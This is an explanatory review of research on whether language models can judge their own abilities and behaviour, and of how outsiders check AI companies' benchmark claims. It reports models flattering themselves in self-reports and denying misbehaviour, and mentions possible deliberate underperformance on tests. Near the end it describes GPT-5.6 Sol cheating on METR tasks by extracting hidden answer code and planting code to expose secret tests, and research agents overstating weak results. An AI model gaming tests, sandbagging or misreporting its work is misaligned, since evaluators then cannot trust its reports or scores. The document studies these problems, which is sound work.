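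Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had memorised solutions to familiar problems and mistaken this for skill. Their results fit that explanation but do not establish it. The researchers kept only problems that a model had twice called feasible, so if its judgments were partly random, they could only shift away from "feasible". Changing the numbers may also have made some problems impossible, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand. Showing each model its unchanged problems again, with the same final instructions, would separate these effects from memorisation. Whatever the cause, a "yes" from one of these models was a poor guide to its answer on a similar task.

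The wording of the question also matters. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt questions from 38 kinds of task, then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence, ability, effort, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals. The researchers treated the ratings only as signals that might predict errors, without assuming that a model feels effort or pleasure.

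Confidence was usually not the best predictor of errors. Ratings of effort and ability matched or beat it for most models, and replacing confidence with the best dimension for each model raised the AUROC by about 0.07 to 0.10 on average. Part of this gain comes from picking that dimension after seeing the results, so a user who had to choose beforehand would gain less. Effort is the natural choice if nothing is known about the task. It predicted errors best on tasks that require reasoning, and effort ratings were less optimistic than confidence ratings. Ability and confidence more often did best on recalling facts, which makes sense because a wrong fact takes no more work to produce than a right one.

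Most of these ratings came after the answer, but the researchers also tested self-assessment before answering, using hard questions that a model could decline. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28 per cent right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it got 32 per cent of its attempted answers right. Telling it to consider its confidence first raised this to 35 per cent, and telling it to consider the effort required raised it to 39 per cent. Gemini 3.0 Flash hardly benefited from any instruction, staying between 52 and 53 per cent. Its ratings helped predict which questions it would get wrong, but it rarely declined them.

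### Predicting other kinds of behaviour

Ezra and colleagues also asked 15 models to predict which words they would associate with a given word, and whether they would refuse a request. In the word task, each model saw candidate words and had to say whether each one would appear in its own list of five associations. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models then available, correctly predicted whether it would answer a request only 32 per cent of the time. Nearly all the models erred most often by predicting a refusal and then answering.

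In the test most relevant to ability, the models ranked groups of four exam questions by how difficult they expected to find them. The larger models put about 70 per cent of pairs in the right order. Models with hidden reasoning answered more of the questions correctly than those without it (88 per cent against 80) but ranked them no better (68.3 against 68.7). However, Ezra and colleagues defined difficulty partly by the length of the model's answer, which decided the order whenever a model got both questions right or both wrong. If errors fell at random, length would decide the order of about seven or eight pairs in ten. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model can predict how long its answers will be.

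*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) introduced a broader benchmark, with nine types of question about a model's own behaviour. In one type, the model predicts whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. In an example based on a school arithmetic problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that adding a misleading fact would make no difference, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92 per cent chance that its program would call a function from a list of common ones, but only one of the five programs it wrote did so.

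To score the answers fairly, Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer, from the model's score. They call the difference skill. Of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill, 0.147 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is better than it sounds, because the highest possible skill is usually below 1. If a model's answers change in only 5 per cent of cases, always predicting "no change" scores 0.95, so even perfect predictions would have a skill of only 0.05.

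Models taking the benchmark also estimate how likely they are to answer a question correctly, but by default they are shown the correct answer, so these estimates differ from ordinary predictions of success. Even when shown the answer, Opus 4.7 gave itself a 60 per cent chance on one question that it got wrong in all five attempts.

### Can training make the predictions better?

People need feedback to judge their abilities well, and developers can supply it to models in large amounts. Yang and colleagues trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question or pass it to a stronger system. They first had each model attempt every question five times to see which ones it could solve. They then compared two training methods. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce the correct decision. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own reasoning and decision, and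 receives +1 if the decision is right and −1 if it is wrong.

Supervised training can change the ability that the model is learning to judge. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on just the decisions about whether mathematics questions were solvable, it kept only 13 per cent of its problem-solving performance. Reinforcement learning left this performance intact and raised the model's decision score from 0.51 to 0.80. The score gives equal weight to solvable and unsolvable questions, and a perfect score is 1. In science the score rose less, from 0.42 to 0.64.

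A model can also learn how often it succeeds without learning which questions it can solve. After supervised training on explanations written by a stronger model, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4 per cent of the mathematics questions itself, close to the 81.8 per cent that it could solve. But it often chose the wrong ones, so only 79.0 per cent of its decisions were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every question. With reinforcement learning, 87.8 per cent of its decisions were correct.

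These results depend on a lenient definition of what a model can solve. In mathematics, a question counted as solvable if the model answered it correctly at least once in five attempts. A question that the model gets right only a fifth of the time would count as solvable about two times in three, yet someone who asked it once would probably get a wrong answer.

Zeng and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which raised the average skill of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B at predicting themselves. Training on one type of question often helped with others, but unevenly. The gains may not come from special access to the models' workings, because the trained models did not consistently predict themselves better than another model predicted them.

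### What high stakes could mean for a model

A one-dollar penalty described in a prompt can change what a model generates even though the model loses no money, perhaps because people write more cautiously about high-stakes decisions. Barkan and colleagues warned models that a failure after a confident prediction would be very costly, and in the software experiment they said that accurate estimates mattered more than fixing the fault. The models were still overconfident, but the researchers never removed or varied the warnings, so the experiments do not show whether stated penalties affect self-reports.

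A better experiment would vary the cost of failure at random and record the model's prediction separately from its decision. Only the decision should change, because the chance of writing a correct program is the same whatever failure costs. If success pays g and failure costs c, a contractor who wants the highest average profit should accept when the chance of success is above c/(g + c). This threshold is 50 per cent when g and c are both one dollar, and 90 per cent when success still pays one dollar but failure costs nine. If a model's stated probability fell as the penalty rose, the estimate would already include some caution, and a user who then applied a stricter threshold would be counting the penalty twice.

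Training comes closer to real stakes, because the developer adjusts the model to make rewarded answers more likely. Yang and colleagues rewarded decisions that matched the model's actual ability, which favours accuracy. If a developer instead rewards answers that people like, and people like confident answers, training will favour exaggeration. A model could exaggerate for this reason without intending to deceive, so the distinction between not knowing and not saying is hard to apply to it. In the contract experiment, at least, the models acted on the probabilities they stated and lost imaginary money, somewhat like the people who bet real money on being better than average.

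Ackerman avoids self-reports by having models play a game. A model sees a teammate's record on earlier questions, then either answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate. If it can predict which questions it would get wrong, it should pass those on more often. Most of the recent models did so to some extent, and newer ones generally did it better. But the effect was weak. The correlation between a model's choices and its earlier results never exceeded 0.3 after controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's topic and length.

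Some models tended not to hand questions to a teammate, even one who had answered every earlier question correctly. Ackerman suspects that their training gave them this habit, which would hide whatever self-knowledge they had. Researchers also worry that a model could deliberately score below its ability on a test. Its low score, like a claimant's, would then not prove that it lacks the ability.

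## Which survey and informant methods work on language models?

When an applicant's self-rating may be wrong or flattering, an employer can change the question or ask someone who has worked with her. Researchers have tried both approaches on language models. Most studies are about traits and habits, such as how cautious a model is, so there is less evidence about ability.

### Flattering answers

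Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that models describe themselves too favorably, reported in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave eight models, all now old, a 100-question test of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability). They asked the questions in batches of one to 20, each in a new session so that the model could not see earlier batches.

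GPT-4 rated its own personality more favorably when it was asked more questions at once. Its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 out of 5 with single questions to 4.20 with batches of 20, while its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Job applicants inflate their conscientiousness by only about 0.45 standard deviations.

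The likely cause is that the models can tell from several questions together that they are taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time when shown five of its questions. GPT-4's answers shifted even on single questions when the researchers told it what the test was. A tendency to agree with every statement explains at most part of the effect, because reversing all the statements still left a shift of 0.54, roughly half the original.

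GPT-4's scores on single questions all lay between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the midpoint of the scale, so it may have moved from a neutral description of itself to a pleasant one. Salecha and colleagues did not compare either description with the model's behavior, so their experiment shows that the answers depend on the setting, but not which answers are more accurate.

### Forced choice on nine models

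Forced choice, in which respondents must choose between equally attractive statements, reduces this kind of self-flattery in models as it does in people. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They invented 50 people with known levels of the Big Five traits and had each model answer as each person twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression.

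The questionnaire had 60 statements. In one version, the model rated each statement separately. In the other, it saw the statements in 30 pairs and indicated which one in each pair was more accurate and by how much. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement was on a nine-point scale, then used an optimisation program to pair statements that had similar ratings but described different traits. One pair was "Pay attention to details" and "Enjoy thinking about things". The largest difference in ratings within any pair was 0.18 points.

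Nine models and five traits gave 45 comparisons between honest and flattering answers. All 45 shifted significantly in the flattering direction when the models rated statements separately, but only four did with matched pairs. The pairs produced half as many answers, which makes any shift harder to detect, but the shifts were also much smaller, though still noticeable in some models.

However, under the honest instruction, scores from the pairs matched the invented personalities less closely than separate ratings did. Most of the correlations were still at least 0.50, and the smaller number of answers may explain some of the weaker match too.

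In this experiment, an answer counted as honest if it fitted the invented person. Okada and colleagues therefore show that matched pairs can limit flattery when a model is told to flatter, but they do not test whether the pairs reveal anything about the model's own behaviour.

### Comparing self-descriptions with behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared what models predicted about themselves with what they did. They tested six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran the last three both with and without hidden reasoning and counted each version as a separate model, for a total of twelve. The nine evaluations include tests of lying under pressure, breaking an airline's booking policy, blackmail and picking a wrong answer because it earns more points, as well as one test of knowledge.

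Each evaluation measures how often a model shows a particular behavior, separately for several situations. For example, one measures how often a model abandons a correct exam answer after a user objects, with each exam subject as a situation. The model predicts its rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A model that makes the same prediction for every subject scores zero.

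| Source of the prediction | Average correlation | Correlation in the knowledge evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its results in other situations | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| An outside analyst, after seeing the same results | 0.28 | 0.19 |
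| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models, each about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

These figures are not comparable with the average of 0.29 for people, which measures how well self-ratings distinguish able people from less able ones. The figures in the table measure how well a single model can tell situations in which it often does something from those in which it rarely does.

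The models could hardly do this from a description alone, partly because they often denied the behaviour altogether. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 per cent of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent about a typical AI assistant. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models answer a question about "you" by stating a policy, but estimate a frequency when the question is about assistants. An employee asked how many deadlines she had missed might similarly answer, "I don't miss deadlines."

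Seeing the exact questions helped, but the models predicted their own behaviour no better than that of AI agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be due to chance. Each model's answers also fitted its own behaviour (0.27) hardly better than other models' behaviour (0.25). The researchers conclude that models describe what they have learned from text about AI assistants in general. Similarly, an applicant who knew only what analysts are usually like could describe herself that way and be right wherever she was typical.

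The largest models' self-reports were not clearly better than those of the smaller models. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, they scored 0.02 higher (95 per cent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest advantage remains possible.

### The outside analyst

The outside analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that was not one of the twelve. The researchers told it which model it was assessing and showed it that model's results in other situations. It predicted the remaining results better than the assessed model did from the same record, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19.

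The analyst may have been better at reading records. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. The models predicted about equally well from their own record (0.24) and from another model's (0.25). A record of past behaviour is therefore useful, but it makes little difference whether the model reading it also produced it. Unlike the former colleague, an outside model has seen only what the researcher gives it, and the researcher could read the same record.

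### The flattering shift

On the six evaluations of harmful behaviour, the models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 15 percentage points when they had only a description and 9 when they saw the exact questions. On the knowledge evaluation, where a high rate reflects well on a model, they predicted higher rates for themselves, by 7 points with the description and 2 with the questions. Social desirability bias would produce this pattern. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, so it needs to be replicated.

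Asking models about AI agents in general removes much of the understatement but doesn't make the individual predictions more accurate. Working from descriptions, the models underestimated their own rates by 19 points on average, and asking about agents in general reduced this to 7 points. The average size of the errors, ignoring direction, was about the same, at 25 and 27 points. For picking wrong answers to earn points, for example, the models' predictions about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their predictions about AI agents in general were 31 points too high.

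### Deniable questions

If the models were concealing accurate answers, a deniable question might bring them out. Blandfort and Pawar tried a list experiment, in which the respondent reports how many items on a list are true but not which ones. Unlike a job applicant, a model can answer the same list a hundred times, so a researcher can estimate the sensitive answer for that model alone.

The researchers ran list experiments on the six smaller models in four evaluations, which took about half of all the calls they made to models for predictions. The estimates' average correlation with behaviour was 0.00 (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.10). Anonymity did not help either. Randomised response worked for one model in one evaluation, as did a question in slang that added that models do this all the time, but neither worked across the group.

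Deniable questions work on people who know the truth but are afraid to admit it. The simplest explanation for the failure is that the models had little accurate information to reveal. But a trained habit of denial might also persist despite any promise of privacy, and one result suggests this. When the researchers explained that they were measuring how often a model picks a wrong answer for points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction of its own rate fell from 75 per cent to zero. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

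### What the knowledge evaluation implies about ability

The knowledge evaluation is the most relevant to claims of ability. It measures the share of multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly, with 20 questions from each of 57 exam subjects. The final test used 23 of these subjects.

Models mostly find the same subjects hard. To estimate how much of a model's pattern of results is its own, Blandfort and Pawar calculate

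model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's results and the average of the other models' results, and c is the highest correlation that random error in the results allows. If c were 0.85, for example, an r of 0.83 would give a share of about 0.05. Their estimate for the knowledge evaluation is 0.04. For keeping to company policy it is as high as 0.97.

A buyer who wants to know which subjects will be hardest for a new model should therefore look at the results of existing models. The new model's self-report adds almost nothing, because its pattern of difficulty is nearly the same as theirs. For the same reason, this evaluation is a poor test of self-knowledge. A model can reach 0.43 by recognising that a question looks difficult, and it does about as well (0.40) when asked about AI agents in general instead of itself.

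Other models can be better informants than the model itself. In a smaller experiment, the six smaller models predicted one another's results by name from descriptions of the subjects. On average, they predicted their own results (0.16) about as well as the others' (0.15), but all five other models predicted Llama 3.3's results better than Llama 3.3 did.

The correlation of 0.83 describes the order of the subjects, not the level of the scores. Results from other models might show that a new model will do worse in law than in geography, but they can't show whether it will score 60 or 90 per cent in law.

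Self-reports did not reliably reveal the models' level of accuracy either. The models underestimated their accuracy by 8 points on average when given a description of the subject and overestimated it by 7 after seeing the exact questions, so a buyer cannot correct for overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount. Models may also differ more on long practical tasks than on exam questions, which would make other models' results a weaker guide.

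### Do models that describe themselves as cautious behave cautiously?

A buyer choosing between models needs to know whether the ones that describe themselves as more cautious really are. Contreras (2026) studied this question in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Earlier researchers had mostly used questionnaires written for people, so their poor results might have come from asking about the wrong things. Contreras instead wrote 300 questions about habits that vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and asked each question 30 times.

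The answers fell into five groups. Contreras calls them responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (keeping to the request and withholding judgment), guardedness (refusing ambiguous requests), boldness (giving original and confident opinions) and verbosity (adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of help). The 25 models also replied to 20 ordinary requests, five times each. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies, and three LLM judges (language models that rate other models' output) rated all 2,500.

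| Trait | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and LLM judges | People's ratings and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-reports and people's ratings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Errors in people's ratings cannot explain such a low figure, because correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 would still have been possible despite those errors. The result for guardedness is especially informative because people's ratings were most consistent on this trait and the LLM judges largely agreed with them. Models that described themselves as more guarded were not rated as more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself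 as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity may be an exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is similar to what psychologists find for people, but with only 25 models the true figure could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

The answers were very consistent but inaccurate. Answers to questions about the same trait agreed closely, with reliabilities of at least 0.93, and the results barely changed between the first 15 rounds and the last 15.

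### Are LLM judges independent informants?

LLM judges are cheap to run and can rate thousands of replies, which makes them attractive to developers as informants. In Contreras's study, their agreement with people averaged 0.51, making them far better guides than self-reports. But there are signs that LLM judges sometimes make the same mistakes as the model they are rating, and when they do, their ratings add little to its self-report.

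The clearest sign is that self-reports of responsiveness correlated with LLM judges' ratings at 0.53 but with people's ratings of the same models at only 0.18. A developer who checked self-reports against LLM judges alone would conclude that models describe their responsiveness fairly well. Adding more LLM judges, or checking that they agree, would not expose the error if they all shared it.

Contreras also tests whether a single quality could explain the correlations among all three sets of scores. Suppose this quality correlates at *a* with self-reports, *b* with the judges' ratings and *c* with people's ratings, and nothing else links the scores. Self-reports and people's ratings should then correlate at *ac*, self-reports and judges' ratings at *ab*, and judges' and people's ratings at *bc*. The product of the last two is *ab²c*, which cannot exceed *ac* because *b²* is at most 1. The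 correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should therefore be at least the product of the other two correlations, which is about 0.32. It was 0.18, which suggests that self-reports and judges' ratings share something that people's ratings lack.

This evidence is suggestive at best. With 25 models, the shortfall from 0.32 could be due to chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042, but checking five unrelated traits would turn up at least one difference that significant by chance about one time in five. The link between self-reports and judges remained after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. One possible explanation is that developers train both the judge and the model toward the same idea of a good assistant.

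Blandfort and Pawar provide stronger evidence that models share errors. In the evaluation of demographic bias, the smaller models' self-reports correlated at 0.74 with one another but at only 0.35 with each model's own behaviour. In the knowledge evaluation, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.12. If each report correlates at 0.12 with the truth and at 0.38 with every other report, the formula for averaging informants limits the average's correlation with the truth to 0.19, however many reports are included.

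The overlap is smaller when models judge something specific. After seeing the exact questions, a model predicted its own knowledge results at 0.43, while the average of the other models' answers reached 0.62. It can therefore help to consult several models about a particular piece of work, even if they add little when they all start from the same general impression.

Judges may also favour their own writing, which researchers call self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models recognise and favour their own text. However, Bai and colleagues found in 2025 that ten models rarely identified their own text better than chance. Contreras avoided the problem by not letting any judge rate models from its own developer, but this does not remove errors that models from different developers share. For example, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the number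 of words in a reply, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the judges seem to have relied much more on length.

Agreement between models can also be a sign of accuracy. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of statements for Okada and colleagues, their ratings correlated at 0.99. The researchers also had both models rate 100 adjectives that people had rated before, and each model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.95. Without the human ratings, the researchers could not have told whether the models were both right or both wrong. A developer who wants to rely on LLM judges should likewise have people rate a sample of the same replies first.

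### Simulated friends and colleagues

In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) used GPT-4o to play 100 characters, each with an assigned personality. GPT-4o also played 15 informants for each character, who were friends, relatives or people from work. Each informant talked with the character in five everyday scenarios, then filled in a 50-question personality test about the character. The character filled in the same test about itself.

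The characters' self-reports correlated with their assigned personalities at 0.93 to 0.97. But the personality description was in the prompt when the model answered the test, so the self-reports show that the model can give answers that match the description, not that it behaves that way.

In a small-scale check, people read the conversations and rated how the characters came across. The observers' reports agreed with these human ratings better than the self-reports did for openness (0.48 against −0.25), agreeableness (0.85 against 0.63) and neuroticism (0.42 against 0.22). The self-reports agreed slightly better for conscientiousness and extraversion.

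The observers also rated the characters as more agreeable than the characters rated themselves, by 0.91 points on a five-point scale. Huang and Hadfi treat this as a bias in the self-reports. The gap could also mean that GPT-4o plays unpleasant characters too politely, or that it is a lenient rater. Human ratings could help decide between these explanations, but the researchers report only how well the rankings agreed.

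Averaging more observers helped up to about five to seven, with little gain beyond that. All of these observers were the same model, so they probably shared many errors that averaging could not remove. Their relationships were also fictional. A simulated sister had only a sentence describing the relationship and five conversations to draw on, rather than a real sister's decades of knowing the applicant. The method is best understood as a way to collect varied samples of behaviour and have an LLM judge rate them.

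### What is easier with models than with people

Some checks that are impractical with people are simple with models. Contreras asked every model 344 questions, including a standard personality test, 30 times each, for a total of more than 10,000 answers per model. Few people would agree to that, and those who did would remember their earlier answers. A model can start each session with no record of the last one, so a researcher can change a single word in a question and see what difference it makes.

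Repeating a question reduces random error but not bias, so thirty answers from one model are not equivalent to thirty informants. Consistency in one format also does not carry over to another. When Contreras measured the same habits with statements to rate and with short scenarios, the two resulting rankings of the models were unrelated.

The greatest advantage is that models are easy to test. Measuring a model's knowledge of all 57 subjects takes 1,140 multiple-choice questions, which a program can administer and mark. So for many abilities, there is little reason to settle for a self-report.

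The test still has to resemble the real task. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write imitation scenarios from descriptions of the evaluations, then observed how each model behaved in them. This was the most expensive method they tried, but its results had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the real evaluations, and 0.01 for knowledge. The correlation was much higher (0.56) for extreme misconduct such as blackmail. They also warn that models may behave differently when they detect a test, which could make the largest models look safer than they are.

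The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it assumes about people | Do models meet the assumption? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed statements | Some people agree with any statement | Partly | Halved GPT-4's flattering shift |
| Forced choice | People try to look good but cannot if both options are equally attractive | Their answers shift as if they did | 4 significant shifts out of 45, instead of 45; not tested against the models' own behaviour |
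| Deniable questions | People know the truth but fear admitting it | Doubtful | List experiments had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour |
| More specific questions | People judge particular tasks better than broad abilities | Partly, but not through special knowledge of themselves | Correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.24 with the exact questions |
| An outside informant | The informant has seen the person act and makes different mistakes | Only if it receives a record, and its mistakes may be shared | 0.28, against 0.19 for the model itself |
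| Several informants | Their errors partly cancel out | Less than with people if the models are alike | Little gain beyond five to seven simulated observers |
| LLM judges in place of human raters | Raters apply a sound standard and have no favourites | Partly | Average correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings |
| Results from similar cases | People in the same group resemble one another | Yes for exam subjects, much less for following company policy | 0.83 for knowledge, 0.53 on average |
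| Direct tests | The tasks resemble the real ones and the person tries | Tests are cheap to repeat, but effort is uncertain | Imitation scenarios reached only 0.14 |

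## How are AI companies' claims about their systems checked by outsiders?

The test results that AI companies publish for their models are self-reports, and the companies can have reasons to want either high or low scores. High scores attract customers and investors, and Anthropic was planning to sell its shares to the public in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic and OpenAI have promised stricter safeguards for models above certain levels of capability, and European law places extra duties on the most powerful models. A company can therefore gain from both a high score in mathematics and a low score on a test of whether its model could take over AI research.

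### One model with two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model had reached the top of ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, and the score depends on how few moves a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the figure, but also reports that Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent on the harness ARC Prize uses to compare all companies' models. A harness is the software that shows a model each screen, carries out its moves and determines how much it can remember.

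OpenAI had objected to the standard harness two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out each game afresh on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead, as ChatGPT does, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

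ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. The standard one keeps only the notes a model selects to carry forward, while the other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features the developer designed. The table gives Astra's scores at four reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
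| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

Both figures are correct, and ARC Prize measured both. The higher one is more useful to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's memory features, and the lower one is more useful to someone comparing companies. Likewise, an employer could test analysts with or without their notes, but should not compare an applicant who had notes with one who had none. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people made this mistake with Astra by comparing its 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per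 cent, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

OpenAI's model o3 had earlier shown a similar gap between the company's score and an outside one. In December 2024 OpenAI said that o3 could solve more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which other models solved less than 2 per cent. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI, which had built FrontierMath, tested it and found a score of about 10 per cent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better harness or a different set of the problems. The higher score, which most people remembered, also came from a different version of o3 that customers could not use. The episode is poor evidence of dishonesty, because OpenAI's original chart had included a lower score close to Epoch's.

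Epoch was not wholly independent either. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose the funding or the access until OpenAI announced o3's score.

### What if the model cheats?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, often summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed what the secret tests would check.

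METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if those tasks are excluded, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Nobody knows how many of the four it could have solved honestly. The time horizon is even more sensitive to this choice because it depends on the longest tasks, and excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of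 these.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach the level of self-improvement that OpenAI calls "Critical". Because the direct test had not settled the question, METR based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

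The wide range also shows why an evaluator should choose the scoring rule before seeing the results. From the same data, a company could report 270 hours to impress customers or 11 hours to stay below a safety threshold.

### How much research does the AI do?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its own models carry out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that 26 per cent of its AI research and development was at this level in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that none was at AL5.

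Anthropic produced these figures by examining Slack messages and other internal records and having its own models rate the work. The claim, the records and the models that rated the work all come from one company. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate work done by AI and the lack of a standard method. An outside team could check the ratings by having people rate a sample of the same records.

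The closest independent evidence is about a different question, whether an AI agent can carry out a whole research project alone. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models and access to computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

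The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented the weak results as substantial findings. They also stopped with hours left and more than half the credit unspent. Other AI systems criticised their drafts dozens of times, often for the same faults the human reviewers found later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

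Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Even taken at face value, the result does not contradict Anthropic's index. People at Anthropic still choose the research questions and supervise the answers, so Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without being able to complete one good study alone.

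Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers that an AI wrote them. This prevents prejudice against AI-written work but lets the developer choose which results to report. If each paper had a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a company that submitted 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one acceptance to announce. Kirgis and colleagues add that acceptance is partly luck. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if judged again.

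### Claims that a model is not too capable

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model.

METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the survey too weak to support it. Few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

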